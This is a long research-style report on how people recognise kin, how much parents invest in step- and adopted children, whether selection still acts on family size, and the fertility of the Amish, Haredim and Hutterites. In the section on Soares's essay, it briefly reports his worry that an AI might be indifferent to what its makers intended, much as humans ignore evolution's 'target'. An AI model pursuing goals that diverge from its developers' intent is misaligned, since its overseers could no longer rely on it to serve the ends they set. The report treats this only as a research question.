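### How people recognize their siblings

In *The architecture of human kin detection*, Lieberman, Tooby and Cosmides (2007) looked for the signs people use to recognize siblings. An older child can watch their mother care for a newborn, which among foragers was very good evidence that the baby was a brother or sister. A younger child can't have seen an older sibling as a newborn and must rely on weaker evidence, which the researchers predicted would be the number of years the two lived together while their parents looked after them. They also argued that children couldn't learn from experience which signs to use, because they would first have to know who their relatives were.

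Because assigning children to households would be unethical, the researchers used existing differences between families. More than 600 people, most of them young adults, described their siblings and said when they had lived with them. Some reported how many favours they had done each sibling in the past month and how willing they would be to donate a kidney. Others said how disgusting they would find sexual contact with a sibling, or ranked 19 wrongs, including sex and marriage between a brother and sister.

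The table shows how strongly each response correlated with the number of years the pair had lived together before the participant turned 18.

| | Participant had not seen the sibling as their mother's newborn | Participant had |
|---|---|---|
| Favours and willingness to donate a kidney | 0.41 | 0.05 |
| Moral opposition to sibling incest | 0.38 | −0.01 |
| Disgust at sex with the sibling (ranking) | 0.33 | −0.10 |
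| Disgust at sex with the sibling (men's ratings) | 0.24 | −0.18 |

The number of years people had lived with a sibling made a difference only for those who hadn't seen the sibling as a newborn with their mother. People who had seen this were generous toward the sibling and averse to incest with them, even if they had lived together only briefly. For the others, it took about 14 to 18 years of living together to develop equally strong feelings.

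People do more favours for siblings they have lived with longer, and are more disgusted by the thought of sex with them. Friendship might explain the favours, but it would hardly explain the disgust. Lieberman and colleagues infer that the brain forms a single estimate of how closely someone is related and uses it to guide both responses.

Some participants knew that an older sibling was a stepsibling or adopted. Among them, years together still correlated with generosity (0.38) and with men's disgust (0.47). If people treated years together only as evidence of a genetic tie, this knowledge should have made the years irrelevant. Lieberman and colleagues conclude that when signs of kinship, such as years together, conflict with a person's beliefs, the signs have the stronger effect.

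That conclusion seems too strong for generosity. The two correlations come from only 22 and 16 pairs of siblings. Once the researchers controlled for years together, beliefs about relatedness did not predict sexual aversion among younger siblings in general, but they did predict generosity (0.29). Years together predicted generosity only weakly (0.12) after controlling for beliefs. So knowing that a stepbrother is not a genetic relative doesn't seem to reduce sexual aversion to him, but it may make people less willing to help him, for example by donating a kidney.

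Most people are right about who their relatives are, so the effect of belief could partly come from signs of kinship that the researchers didn't measure. *Sibling Relations in Patchwork Families*, a study of blended families, cites experiments on facial resemblance as evidence that people are kinder to those who seem to be kin. Its own main finding is that living together influences sibling relations more than genetic relatedness does.

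### Stepchildren

A stepfather usually knows that his stepchild isn't genetically his. In *Paternal Care by Genetic Fathers and Stepfathers I*, Anderson, Kaplan and Lancaster (1999) used long interviews with about 1,325 men in Albuquerque, from the same project that tested whether having a small family brings benefits later. The researchers grouped the children by whether they were the man's genetic children or stepchildren, and by whether he was still with their mother.

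| | Genetic child, current partner | Genetic child, former partner | Stepchild, current partner | Stepchild, former partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attended college | 61% | 43% | 39% | 13% |
| College students he gave money to | 75% | 55% | 52% | 29% |
| Yearly spending, ages 0–17 | $2,570 | $1,888 | $1,861 | $156 |
| Yearly spending, ages 18–24 | $4,293 | $1,535 | $1,828 | $483 |
| Hours a week together, ages 5–12 | 20.1 | 9.5 | 16.2 | – |

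Men spent about as much on their current partner's children as on their own genetic children by a former partner. Anderson and colleagues explain this by arguing that men look after children both for the children's welfare and for the sake of their relationship with the mother, who is more likely to stay with someone who treats her children well. Living in the same house can't be the whole explanation, because men were about as generous to a current partner's children of college age, most of whom had moved out.

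If this is right, a stepfather's generosity is weak evidence that genes don't matter to him, because he may be generous partly for the mother's sake. The men's spending after a separation is more informative. They spent $156 a year on each former stepchild under 18, about a twelfth of what they spent on a genetic child by a former partner, which suggests that living with a child isn't enough to create a lasting paternal bond. The figures cover schooling, clothes, hobbies, pocket money, medical bills and gifts, so court-ordered child support doesn't obviously account for the difference.

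However, that age group included only 24 former stepchildren, and once the researchers allowed for income, education and other differences, the gap between them and the men's genetic children with former partners could easily have been due to chance. The evidence on college is firmer. The odds of attending were about a fifth as high for former stepchildren as for genetic children with former partners. Some of these men may have lived with their stepchildren only briefly, and many of the stepchildren presumably had another father to turn to.

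Men who become stepfathers may also differ from other fathers in ways that affect how they treat any child, which complicates comparisons between the two groups. *Men's financial expenditures on children* (Anderson, Kaplan and Lancaster, 2001) reports that men with both genetic children and stepchildren in their current relationship invested similarly in both. That would be surprising if fathers cared most about genetic ties. But a man might also avoid openly favouring his genetic child over his stepchild because his partner would object.

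### Adopted children

When a couple adopt together, neither partner is looking after the other's genetic child. In *Adoptive Parents, Adaptive Parents* (2007), the sociologists Laura Hamilton, Simon Cheng and Brian Powell used a national survey of young schoolchildren to compare such couples with other American families. Adoptive couples invested more in their children than any other type of family. They also tended to have more money and education. After the researchers adjusted for this, adoptive couples invested about as much as couples raising their own genetic children.

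This could still be due to selection. People who adopt have usually wanted a child badly enough to spend years getting one, and agencies reject applicants who seem unlikely to cope, whereas other couples can have a child by accident. *Adoption Status and Parental Investments* (Gibby, Wikle and Thomas, 2021) therefore compared adopted and genetic children of the same parents. In an American time-use survey of 1,152 children, parents spent less time with their adopted children, including less time one-on-one. In a separate survey of 34,673 children, 90% were in families that sent either all of their children to private school or none. In the remaining families, adopted children were less likely to attend private school than their non-adopted siblings.

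In *Differential parental investment in families with both adopted and genetic children* (2009), Kyle Gibson also studied families with both kinds of children and found that parents invested more in the adopted ones. The adopted children were also more likely to have had problems, such as being arrested or needing treatment for addiction or mental illness. Gibson concluded that parents gave them more because they needed more help, not because they were the favourites.

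These findings may not conflict as much as they seem to. Comparing siblings removes differences between parents but not differences between children, and many adopted children had a hard start in life. A troubled teenager can cost a lot of money and still be hard to spend time with. A disabled child may get better support at a public school than at a private one. So neither comparison isolates the effect of genes.

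All three studies found that parents invested substantially in children they knew were not genetically related to them. This is very hard to explain if parents love a child for its genes. But it doesn't contradict the choices couples make at fertility clinics, because those couples don't yet have a child to love. Genes seem to matter a good deal when people decide which child to have, and much less once they are raising it.

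### Kidneys and wills

People behave towards relatives in general roughly as Hamilton's rule would suggest. *Investigating the detection of parent-child relationships in early childhood* cites a study in which adults were more willing to donate a kidney or serve time in jail for their own child than for a niece, a nephew or a friend's child. Those choices were hypothetical, but wills distribute real money. In *Inheritance of Wealth as Human Kin Investment* (1987), Smith, Kish and Crawford examined the wills of 1,000 people in British Columbia. About 46% of the wealth went to relatives with a relatedness of one half, 8% to those with a relatedness of one quarter, and less than 1% to those with a relatedness of one eighth. Most of the rest went to spouses, and less than 8% went to unrelated people and organizations.

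The pattern fits a concern for genes, but it would look much the same if people left money to whoever they had lived with longest and knew best. Relatedness alone can't explain it. A full sibling is as closely related as a child, but children received about 39% of the wealth and siblings about 8%. Favoring children makes sense in terms of fitness, since the siblings of someone who dies old will have no more children, but it makes just as much sense if people love the children they brought up more than they love their siblings.

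A better test would need heirs who share a person's genes but lack the usual signs of kinship. Durov's heirs include such a group, since his will gives the children from his sperm donations the same treatment as the children he knows. This is weak evidence about people in general, because he is only one person and an eccentric billionaire.

### Acting on a DNA test

A DNA test gives people direct evidence of genetic ties, which no ancestor had. The results would not surprise most families. Lieberman and colleagues cite studies from 1991 and 2000 which suggest that the kinship people report is genetically correct in 95% to 98% of cases. Kermyt Anderson, who led the Albuquerque research on stepfathers, later reviewed 67 studies in *How Well Does Paternity Confidence Match Actual Paternity?* (2006). Among men who were confident that a child was theirs, the typical rate of misattributed paternity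 was about 1.7%. Among men with serious doubts, many of whom were contesting paternity, it was about 30%, so most of them were still the father. People sometimes quote a figure of one in three for fathers in general, but it comes from this second group.

Evolutionary theory predicts that men will do less for a child who probably isn't theirs, as Anderson, Kaplan and Lancaster note in *Demographic Correlates of Paternity Confidence and Pregnancy Outcomes Among Albuquerque Men*. They tested this prediction in *Confidence of Paternity, Divorce, and Investment in Children by Albuquerque Men* (2007). Men who suspected or were sure that their wife's child wasn't theirs were more likely to divorce her. After a divorce, they were less involved in the child's education and spent less time with the child in a group, but no less time alone together.

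These men might have been reacting to their wives' infidelity as much as to the child's genes. Reactions to negative paternity tests are ambiguous in the same way, since a man who gets that result usually also learns that his partner slept with someone else and perhaps lied about it for years.

In 1994, staff at a clinic in Cannes sent two newborn girls home with the wrong parents, separating genetic parenthood from raising a child. About ten years later, a father who had noticed how little his daughter looked like him took a paternity test. It was negative, and a further test showed that his former partner wasn't the girl's genetic mother either. Nobody had been unfaithful, so the parents were responding to the genetic information alone. It made them want to find the child who carried their genes, but after the two families met, each kept the daughter they had raised and loved.

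Courts often give little weight to genes once a man has become a child's legal father. In *Michael H. v. Gerald D.* (1989), blood tests put the probability that Michael was a girl's father at over 98%. But her mother was married to Gerald, and California law presumed that a husband living with his wife was the father of her children. The US Supreme Court upheld that law. The Uniform Parentage Act, a model law for American states, generally gives a husband two years from the birth to challenge his paternity. After that, he may have to support the child even if a test shows he isn't the father.

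These rules protect children who need a stable parent, so they are poor evidence of what men want. Still, legislators would have little reason to set a deadline if men never tried to give up a child after a negative paternity test.

People conceived with donor sperm or eggs are a clearer case, because they may look for relatives they have never lived with. Jadva, Freeman and colleagues surveyed 165 of them in *Experiences of offspring searching for and contacting their donor siblings and donor* (2010). Of these, 64% were looking for both their donor and half-siblings from the same donor, and most of the others were looking for one or the other. Those who had learned of their origins as adults were more likely to give medical reasons, while those who had known since childhood tended to cite curiosity. The researchers recruited them through a registry that helps people search, so the percentages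 don't apply to donor-conceived people in general.

Growing up together can't explain this interest, since the searchers had never lived with the relatives they wanted to find. They seem to care about the genetic tie as a fact about themselves. But the interest has little to do with fitness. Meeting a half-brother at thirty doesn't give either sibling more children, and someone who wanted to raise their inclusive genetic fitness would care more about helping him start a family than about whether they look alike.

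### Children without genomes

In *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* (So8res, 2022), Nate Soares uses three thought experiments to argue that people don't care about genetic fitness itself. The mildest extends his earlier point about food to scenery and art. Someone offers to replace your enjoyment of them with mechanical reasoning that serves your fitness better, and to make you more attractive if losing the enjoyment would put off potential partners. Soares wouldn't accept, and he thinks somebody who really wanted to maximize their fitness would.

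In another example, Soares grants that people want children and love them very much, but asks whether they fundamentally care that their children have genomes. He imagines children who are going to move their minds onto computers and leave their biological bodies behind, and asks whether their parents would object that this destroyed almost everything of value about them. He expects that the parents would go on loving them.

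He is probably right about most parents, though adoption is better evidence for his view than the thought experiment, since adoptive parents love children who carry none of their genes. The thought experiment involves a child the parents already love, so it is evidence about what keeps parents attached to a child, but it shows very little about what they wanted before they had one.

Soares's harshest offer is to kill you now and use your atoms to build whatever would best spread your genes. A pure fitness-maximizer would consider this one of the best offers possible, though nearly everyone else would find it horrifying.

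This is a good argument against the view that people maximize fitness, but not against the view that their goals partly match it. People who refuse the offer might want descendants very much and also want to stay alive.

Soares tries to deal with this by saying he would gladly let someone kill him if the replacement pursued his deepest values instead. Dying, then, isn't what makes the original offer so bad for him. But he also expects that such a replacement would soon bring him back, so he isn't really comparing two permanent deaths.

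Answers to such questions are also weak evidence in general. One reader replied that what people say about imaginary choices may depend on what is socially acceptable. Another reader, a parent, did care about children's genomes. This reader would consider giving up visual pleasure in exchange for ten more children and enough money to give them a good start, as long as no other mental ability was lost. Parents may answer differently from people without children, but nobody seems to have surveyed either group.

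The AI researcher Alex Turner, who writes as TurnTrout, made a more basic objection in a comment on Soares's essay. He thinks the question about genomes is irrelevant because the history of selection doesn't settle what should count as a copy. When our ancestors passed something of themselves on to a child, they always did so through genes. That history fits equally well with a target of spreading genes and a target of spreading any information made from parts of oneself, whether it is stored in DNA or in a computer. By the broader standard, a parent who loves a child that exists on a computer hasn't departed from the target.

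Soares largely accepts the premise. He writes that evolution isn't the sort of thing that can want one outcome and not another, and Turner asks why, in that case, he raised the question about genomes at all. Soares's answer is that the ambiguity is no comfort. People wouldn't change what they love even if evolution had clearly favoured genes, and he fears that an AI would be just as indifferent to what its makers had meant. (Whether AI systems would behave like this is a separate question.)

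Turner's objection works well against the example of children on computers. A child without a genome adds nothing to genetic fitness, but no ancestor faced a choice that could have made parents care about the difference. The objection is much weaker for adoption. Our ancestors sometimes met children who weren't theirs, and anyone who raised only unrelated children left no genetic descendants, so selection had plenty of opportunity to make people care whose child they were raising. Many people do care when they choose how to become parents, but those who adopt can still love the child as their own.

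## Is natural selection still acting on how many children people have?

Some people raise only adopted children, while others have four or more of their own. If such differences in the number of genetic children are even partly heritable, natural selection is still acting on them.

Many people assume that natural selection on family size has stopped in rich countries, where nearly all children survive and couples choose how many to have. Henneberg and Rühli defend a version of this view. They argue that birth control practically ended selection on fecundity, the biological capacity to have children, because most women came to have one or two children regardless of their capacity. They also think genes now explain almost none of the variation in family size. Geneticists can test both claims using DNA and family records from hundreds of thousands of people.

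### Measuring selection in a single generation

Researchers usually begin with relative lifetime reproductive success, which is a person's number of children divided by the average for people born in the same year. If the average is two, a woman with three children scores 1.5. Dividing by the average removes the effect of baby booms and busts. The count is reliable only for people who have finished having children, so *Human Capital Mediates Natural Selection in Contemporary Humans* (Hugh-Jones and Abdellaoui, 2022) included only women over 45 and men over 50.

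The researchers then need something to compare with family size. It can be a trait, such as height or schooling, or a polygenic score, which predicts a trait by adding up the small effects of many genetic variants (about 1.3 million in this study). They rescale the score so that its average is 0 and its standard deviation is 1, and fit a straight line:

relative reproductive success = α + β × score.

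The slope, β, is the expected change in the average score from one generation to the next. For example, suppose half of a population scores −1 and has 2.1 children each, while the other half scores +1 and has 1.9 each. Dividing by the average of two children gives a relative reproductive success of 1.05 for the low scorers and 0.95 for the high scorers. Relative success falls by 0.10 as the score rises by 2, so the slope is −0.05.

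For every 210 times a low scorer appears as the parent of a child in the next generation, a high scorer appears 190 times, so the average parent's score is (190 − 210)/400, or −0.05. Children inherit, on average, the midpoint of their parents' scores, so their average is also −0.05, the same as the slope.

This is a case of the Robertson–Price identity, under which the change in a genetic quantity over one generation equals the covariance between that quantity and relative fitness. A regression slope is the covariance divided by the variance of the score, which is 1 here, so the slope equals the covariance. The calculation does not depend on why high scorers have fewer children.

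### How heritable is the number of children?

Predicting the change in a trait takes one more step, because children inherit only part of what made their parents different from other people. The heritability of a trait is the share of its variation in a population that comes from genetic differences. The breeder's equation uses it to predict the response to selection:

*R* = *h*² × *S*.

Here *h*² is the heritability and *S* is the difference between the average parent and the average person, counting each parent once per child. *R* is the expected change in the next generation if conditions stay the same.

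The equation also applies when the trait is the number of children. For *Human Fertility, Molecular Genetics, and Natural Selection in Modern Societies*, Tropf, Stulp and colleagues (2015) studied a group of Dutch women who had 2.25 children on average, with a standard deviation of 1.20. If we count each woman once per child, so that a mother of four counts four times and a childless woman not at all, the average rises to 2.89. *S* is the difference, 0.64. If heritability is 10% and fathers vary as much as mothers, the next generation would have about 0.06 more children per person.

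Tropf and colleagues estimated the 10% figure by comparing the DNA of 6,758 unrelated women from Britain and the Netherlands and testing whether those who shared slightly more common variants also had more similar family sizes. The standard error was five percentage points, so the true figure could easily be 2% or 18%. They estimated 15% for age at first birth.

Earlier studies of twins and other relatives had put the heritability of these two traits as high as 40% or 50%. Relatives share habits and expectations about family life as well as genes, which may have inflated those estimates. Tropf's method avoids this problem but misses the effects of rare variants, so its estimate is probably too low. A modest heritability also fits the theoretical expectation, noted by Gao (2024) in *Unveiling recent and ongoing adaptive selection in human populations*, that traits closely tied to fitness should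 have low heritability.

Henneberg and Rühli also argue that birth control leaves little variation for selection to act on, because modern families are so similar in size. They use an index, the variance in number of children divided by the square of the average, that gives an upper limit on how fast selection could act through births. The index was 0.30 in the village of Chmielno and 0.10 among the small-town schoolteachers.

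But 31 schoolteachers don't represent modern populations well. Tropf's figures give an index of 0.28 for the Dutch women and 0.34 for the British women, about the same as in Chmielno, where six children were normal. The modern averages are low, but some of these women had no children and others had as many as nine, so family size varied about as much relative to the average.

### An island without birth control

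The clearest case of people evolving within a few generations comes from Île aux Coudres, a small island in the St Lawrence River in Quebec. Milot, Mayer and colleagues (2011), in *Evidence for evolution in response to natural selection*, used church registers to reconstruct the lives of women who married there between 1800 and 1939. Milot and colleagues call the population contemporary, but its couples used no birth control, so the study doesn't cover the kind of novel conditions this report is about.

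Thirty families settled on the island in the eighteenth century, and their descendants often married each other. Families had the same religion and similar amounts of land, which makes it easier to separate the effects of genes from those of wealth or custom. Women who had their first child earlier raised more children in total. Over 140 years, the average age at first birth fell from about 26 to 22.

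Better food could have caused this without any genetic change, so the researchers used the family tree to estimate how far each woman's genes raised or lowered her age at first birth. They made the estimate with and without women who had very long gaps between births, because those gaps could mean either low fertility or a period away from the island. With those women included, heritability was 55% and the genetic part of the age at first birth fell by 3.0 years. Without them, heritability was 30% and the fall was 1.7 years.

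Genes also become more or less common by chance, especially in a small population. When Milot and colleagues simulated variants passing down the same family tree at random, they found a 0.9% chance of a trend as large as the first and a 5.8% chance of one as large as the second. Selection is therefore the most likely explanation, though the second result is weaker evidence. Island women were also marrying earlier while the age at marriage was steady in the rest of rural Quebec and rising in its towns, which makes a general change in customs a less likely explanation.

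The island data don't show what the variants did. A woman's age at first birth depended almost entirely on when she married, so the variants might have made girls mature sooner, attract husbands sooner or want to leave home sooner. Wanting a particular number of children would have had little effect, since couples had no reliable way to act on it.

### Variants that are spreading now

Much larger genetic studies cover people who could use modern contraception. In *Genome-wide analysis identifies genetic effects on reproductive success and ongoing natural selection*, Mathieson and colleagues (2023) tested variants across the genome in 785,604 people of European ancestry. They found 43 loci (places in the genome) where variants correlated with either the number of children or childlessness. According to Gao, the people in such studies were mostly born between the 1950s and the 1970s.

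One of these loci contains the *FADS* genes, which help the body make certain fatty acids from food. DNA from ancient skeletons suggests that selection has favoured particular variants there for thousands of years, and one of them still predicts how many children people have. However, Gao found no evidence of such long-term selection in one direction at the two regions most closely associated with the number of children.

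Hugh-Jones and Abdellaoui studied traits rather than single loci. They computed 33 polygenic scores for 409,629 white British people in UK Biobank, a health database of volunteers, and tested each one with the slope described above. After weighting the sample to resemble the general population, they found that 23 of the 33 slopes were clearly different from zero. Scores that predict more education, higher earnings and better health are becoming less common, while scores for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) and depression are becoming more common. They also measured selection among the volunteers' parents by counting the volunteers' siblings, and found much the same pattern.

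In *Natural Selection Across Three Generations of Americans*, Hugh-Jones and Edwards (2024) repeated the test on a far smaller sample of 8,827 white Americans, most of them born between 1920 and 1960. Only five of 68 scores had a clear effect individually. But across all the scores, the more a score predicted extra schooling, the more it predicted fewer children, with a correlation of −0.83. Selection ran in the same direction among the participants' parents and children, although those correlations were weaker.

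A study of 129,808 Icelanders born between 1910 and 1990 provides evidence that such selection has already changed a population. Genetic variants that predict more education became rarer over time, according to Meitern and Hõrak's (2025) description of the study in *Natural selection on reproductive timing varies by education in twentieth-century Estonia*.

### Schooling and family size in Estonia

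Meitern and Hõrak's own study uses population records rather than DNA. They took the number of children and level of schooling of Estonians born between 1925 and 1977 from the national population register, which avoids the problem of relying on volunteers.

| Highest level of education | Average children, women | Average children, men |
|---|---|---|
| Primary | 2.14 | 1.64 |
| Tertiary | 1.74 | 1.98 |

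Selection therefore acted in opposite directions in men and women. The pattern in women held throughout the period, but education made little difference to how many children men had until the cohorts born in the 1950s.

The timing suggests an economic cause. In 1989, at the end of the Soviet period, university graduates in Estonia earned only 8% more than the average wage. The market economy of the 1990s greatly increased the financial return on education, and men with only primary schooling lost income and jobs. Meitern and Hõrak suggest that education then began to matter more to women choosing a partner. If so, the economic change affected which men had the chance to become fathers, and the men's desire for children need not have changed.

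Part of the men's pattern may come from missing records. The register always links a birth to the mother, but links it to a father only if she names him. If poorly educated men are more often left unnamed, their true average is higher than 1.64. This wouldn't affect the figures for women.

Register data also can't show how much of a difference in family size passes to the next generation. In Iceland, men with more schooling did not have fewer children, but selection in men still acted against genetic variants that predict more schooling. A trait can also strongly predict family size for reasons unrelated to genes. The Estonian study is therefore good evidence about who has more children, but weaker evidence about how the population is evolving.

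### Capacity, desire or the price of time?

Many of the 43 loci that Mathieson and colleagues found are linked to aspects of the body such as puberty, sex hormones, the age of menopause and endometriosis, a disease that can make it hard to conceive. At one locus, variants that predict more children also predict a shorter reproductive lifespan. These findings are evidence against Henneberg and Rühli's claim that selection on fecundity has practically ended, though selection may well be weaker than it was.

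None of these effects requires people to differ in how much they want children, but the effects may still depend on people wanting children. For example, variants that affect endometriosis can change family size only among women who have sex without contraception or whose contraception fails. Many of those women are trying for a baby, but a highly fertile woman is also more likely to conceive by accident, and the genetic results don't separate planned from accidental conceptions.

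Other loci seem to involve behaviour. *Estimating direct and indirect genetic effects on offspring phenotypes* reports that several loci associated with the number of children lie near genes that earlier studies had linked to age at first sex, number of sexual partners, education or risk-taking. The nearest gene isn't always the one responsible for the association, so these links are only suggestive. They fit a desire for sex, or a lack of caution, at least as well as a desire for children.

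The lack of an obvious "wish for children" locus doesn't prove much either, because a desire probably depends on thousands of variants with tiny effects, which are harder to detect than a variant that acts directly on a hormone. None of the 68 scores in the American study measures the wish for children, so that study could not have directly detected selection on it.

Hugh-Jones and Abdellaoui explain much of the pattern by earning power, using an economic model in which people get satisfaction from income and from children:

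*U* = *u*(*Y*) + *aN*.

A parent has *N* children, values each one by an amount *a*, and gets satisfaction *u*(*Y*) from income *Y*. Each child takes up a share *b* of the parent's working time, so at a wage *W* the parent earns (1 − *bN*)*W*. Another child is worth having if *a* is greater than the satisfaction the parent loses by earning less.

A higher wage has two opposite effects on how many children people choose to have. Time away from work costs more money, which discourages having children, but each pound matters less to someone who already has plenty. These effects cancel out if the value of an extra pound halves whenever income doubles, but if it falls more slowly, the better paid have fewer children. Suppose someone earning four times as much values an extra pound half as much. A child costs this person four times as many pounds, so the sacrifice is twice as great.

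Under this explanation, variants that raise earning power become rarer because people who carry them give up more income when they spend time with children. This fits the finding that scores associated with higher earnings predict smaller families. Educational attainment also accounted for part of the effect of 22 of the 23 scores with clear slopes. The median share was only 25%, but the researchers argue that a better measure of earning power would explain more.

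They considered and rejected the idea that the scores might instead reflect differences in *a*, the wish for children. In their model, such differences should affect family size most among people with high earning power. But selection in Britain was several times as strong in the lowest income group as in the highest, and it was also stronger among the least educated.

This argument is indirect, because the researchers didn't measure how much anybody wanted children. It also depends on differences between groups that only partly reappeared in the United States. Hugh-Jones and Edwards found stronger selection among poorer Americans for 49 of the 68 scores, but among less educated Americans for only 33, about as many as expected by chance. The wish for children is probably not the main explanation for the British pattern, but it could still contribute.

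The economic model doesn't support the total-divergence claim, though. It assumes that people value children, since someone whose *a* was zero would have none. If the model is right, people with high-earning variants may want children as much as everyone else does but have fewer because they would have to give up more. Their desire for children would still lead to reproduction but would compete with other desires, as the partial miss implies. The model isn't evidence of that desire, however, because it assumes it.

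### Small shifts and imperfect data

All these shifts are small. Over about 30 years of births in UK Biobank, several average scores moved by around 5% of a standard deviation, and emigration or differences in who volunteered could account for some of that. Hugh-Jones and Edwards suggest treating a shift of 0.1 standard deviations in a generation as substantial. With a downward shift of that size, about 54% of children would fall below their parents' average, compared with 50% with no shift.

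Existing scores capture only part of the genetic influence on a trait, and this error makes selection look weaker than it is. Hugh-Jones and Edwards correct for it by multiplying each slope by √(*h*²/*R*²), where *h*² is the trait's heritability and *R*² is the share of its variation that the score predicts. If a trait is 50% heritable and its score predicts 12.5% of the variation, the corrected slope is twice the measured one. After such a correction, they estimate that selection lowers average IQ by about 0.6 points a generation, though they describe this figure as only a guess. Environmental changes raised measured IQ over the same period.

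Relying on volunteers is another source of error. UK Biobank participants differ from other people in health and education, and weighting the sample to allow for this made the estimated effects 48% larger on average. Gao adds that studies of family size leave out everyone who died before finishing their reproductive years. Mikhailova (2023), in *Problems with studying directional natural selection in humans*, also points out that few studies cover people who aren't white. The British and American results may not hold elsewhere, especially if they depend on wages and the cost of childcare.

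Confounding is a deeper worry, because a genetic score for education may predict family size partly by reflecting the neighbourhood or the kind of home people grew up in. Siblings share most of that background, so researchers often compare them. In *Polygenic prediction of occupational status GWAS elucidates genetic and environmental interplay*, a study of more than 29,500 siblings, the power of genetic scores to predict occupational status fell by more than half in comparisons between siblings, and the results for education and income were similar. Fletcher, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting polygenic score effects in sibling analysis*, warn that comparing siblings also generally fails to isolate the direct effect of genes.

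A variant becomes rarer if people who carry it have fewer children, even if the real reason is where they live, so confounding doesn't undermine the claim that selection continues. It does undermine predictions about how traits will change. If more than half of a score's apparent effect on schooling comes from family background, a shift in the score will change schooling less than half as much as a simple forecast implies. These sibling studies tested predictions about jobs, education and income, so they didn't measure how much of the scores' correlation with family size comes from background.

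Social change also has much larger effects than selection of this size. Meitern and Hõrak cite slopes for education in UK Biobank of −0.061 for women and −0.009 for men, an average of −0.035. If schooling were 40% heritable with a standard deviation of three years, the breeder's equation would predict a loss of about 0.04 years of schooling, or roughly two weeks, per generation. People in rich countries instead gained years of schooling over the twentieth century.

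The contrast is even sharper for age at first birth. On Île aux Coudres, selection lowered it by at most about three years over 140 years. Among university-educated women in Estonia, it rose by three years between the 1966 and 1977 birth cohorts, even though women who had their first child younger had more children. Tropf and colleagues likewise found that genetic variants associated with earlier births were also associated with larger families, at a time when European women were having children increasingly late.

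*Sexual dimorphism in the genetic influence on human childlessness* reports that people whose polygenic score for age at first birth was one standard deviation higher had about 1.25 times the odds of remaining childless. Studies limited to parents, such as the Estonian analysis of birth timing, leave out childless people, so they may underestimate how strongly selection favours having a first child early.

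### Does continuing selection show that people pursue fitness?

These results show that natural selection hasn't stopped, but they are little evidence that people pursue genetic fitness. In UK Biobank, selection was strongest among people who became parents young, had had more than three sexual partners or weren't living with a partner. Some of them may have wanted a baby early and others may have had one by accident, but a genetic variant that increased either kind of birth would spread.

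Hugh-Jones and Abdellaoui checked whether risk-taking could explain their results. People who described themselves as risk-takers differed from others in how many children they had, but controlling for risk-taking barely changed the slopes. The measure was a single yes-or-no question, so it may have missed carelessness that leads to unplanned births. Even ruling out carelessness would not show that the spreading variants make people want children.

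A more direct test would be to ask many people who don't yet have children how many they want, and compare their answers with their DNA. If the variants that predict larger families also predicted a stronger wish for children, selection would be acting through that wish. The closest evidence is a twin study by Rodgers and colleagues, cited by Tropf and colleagues, which found that some genetic influences affect both the decision to have a first child and the number of children people eventually have. An inherited wish for children could produce that result, but so could inherited differences in finding a partner or earning a living, since people consider both before deciding to start a family.

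## Will high-fertility groups close the gap?

Selection on genetic scores shifts a population's averages very slowly, but the growth of high-fertility communities can change a population much faster. A few religious groups in rich countries average about six children per woman, roughly what an ordinary couple could raise. If their children have equally large families and everyone else keeps having fewer than two children, these groups will make up a growing share of the population and average family size will rise. Some researchers expect low fertility to end this way.

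### Amish, Haredim and Hutterites

| | Population | Children per woman | Young people who stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amish, North America | 421,200 (June 2026) | 6.1 | 85% or more |
| Haredim, Israel | 1.45 million (2025) | 6.5 | – |
| Hutterites, North America | 58,392 (2024) | over 10 until about 1950, 4.8 by 1990 | 98% into the 1970s, lower now |

The Amish are a mostly rural Christian group who travel by horse and buggy. The estimates of their population and of how many stay Amish come from Elizabethtown College's *Amish Population Profile 2026*. The fertility figure comes from Cory Anderson of Penn State, who used records of more than 263,000 Amish people. Married Amish women average 7.2 children by age 50. Stone and Anderson checked the records against a separate government survey, and both gave just over six children per woman.

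Haredim (ultra-Orthodox Jews) make up 14.3% of Israel's population, according to the Israel Democracy Institute's 2025 yearbook, as reported by Israel National News.

The Haredi population's growth rate gives a rough idea of how many Haredim stay. With 6.5 children per woman and an average childbearing age of 28, a community that lost nobody would grow by about 4% a year. If a fifth of each generation left and nobody joined, it would grow by about 3.2%. The Israel Democracy Institute's *Annual Statistical Report on Ultra-Orthodox (Haredi) Society in Israel 2022* (2022) puts growth at around 4%, so probably not many more people leave than join.

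The Hutterites, who share their property and live in colonies of about a hundred people, were once the standard example of very high fertility. But Anabaptist World's *Census documents growth of Hutterite population, colonies* reports that their birth rate more than halved within a few decades. The number of colonies grew by only 12.6% between 2009 and 2024, whereas the Amish population grew by 32% in the nine years to 2026.

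*Trends in Cohort Fertility of the Dariusleut Hutterite Population*, a study of one of the three main Hutterite branches, traces the steep fall in fertility to women born in 1931–35. Later marriage could not explain it. Married women were having fewer children from age 30 onwards, as one would expect if couples had begun to stop when they had enough. Almost no one was leaving the colonies at the time, so fertility fell among people who had kept their religion, neighbours and shared property.

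Fertility also stayed high for a while among American Mormons, but their families have since become smaller. Religion News Service's *The incredible shrinking Mormon American family* (2019) puts their fertility rate at 3.31 in 1981, when the national rate was 1.81. As late as 1969, their church's leaders formally advised members against birth control.

### What keeps the families large?

Religious teaching is an obvious possible explanation for the high fertility of the Amish, who reject birth control, according to The American Spectator's *Amish Population Surpasses 400,000*. The article describes a study of people who speak Pennsylvania Dutch, the Amish language. The study found modest signs that some couples spaced births by abstaining from sex at certain times, starting in their late thirties. It found no sign that couples who lived on farms and had no phone limited births at any age.

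Early marriage adds to the effect. Amish women marry at about 21. The Israel Democracy Institute lists early marriage, modern medicine and living standards among the causes of Haredi population growth.

Amish children usually leave school after the eighth grade, at about 14. If parents have small families because education makes each child expensive, as Kaplan and colleagues argue, the Amish avoid most of that expense. Many Haredi men spend years in religious study instead of paid work, so their communities also reward something other than a high salary. But Haredi women have been taking jobs at relatively high rates and still average 6.5 children, so paid work for women doesn't seem to be enough to end large families.

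Isolation may matter as much as doctrine. *The cultural evolution of fertility decline* (Colleran, 2016) reviews models in which a girl first learns from her mother how many children to have, and later picks up other ideas from teachers, friends and people she admires. If few such ideas come from outside the family, a preference for small families can't spread. Colleran cites the Amish and similar groups as closed communities where most people a young woman meets will tell her much the same thing about children.

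The community also makes it easier to raise children and harder to consider leaving. Relatives live nearby, and Mennonite World Review describes a society where old people are looked after and work, church and school overlap. Families who need farmland can move, and the Amish founded 43 new settlements in the year to June 2026.

Nobody has yet worked out how much each of these causes contributes. Cory Anderson says no rigorous statistical models exist to explain why fertility fell in some American groups and not in others.

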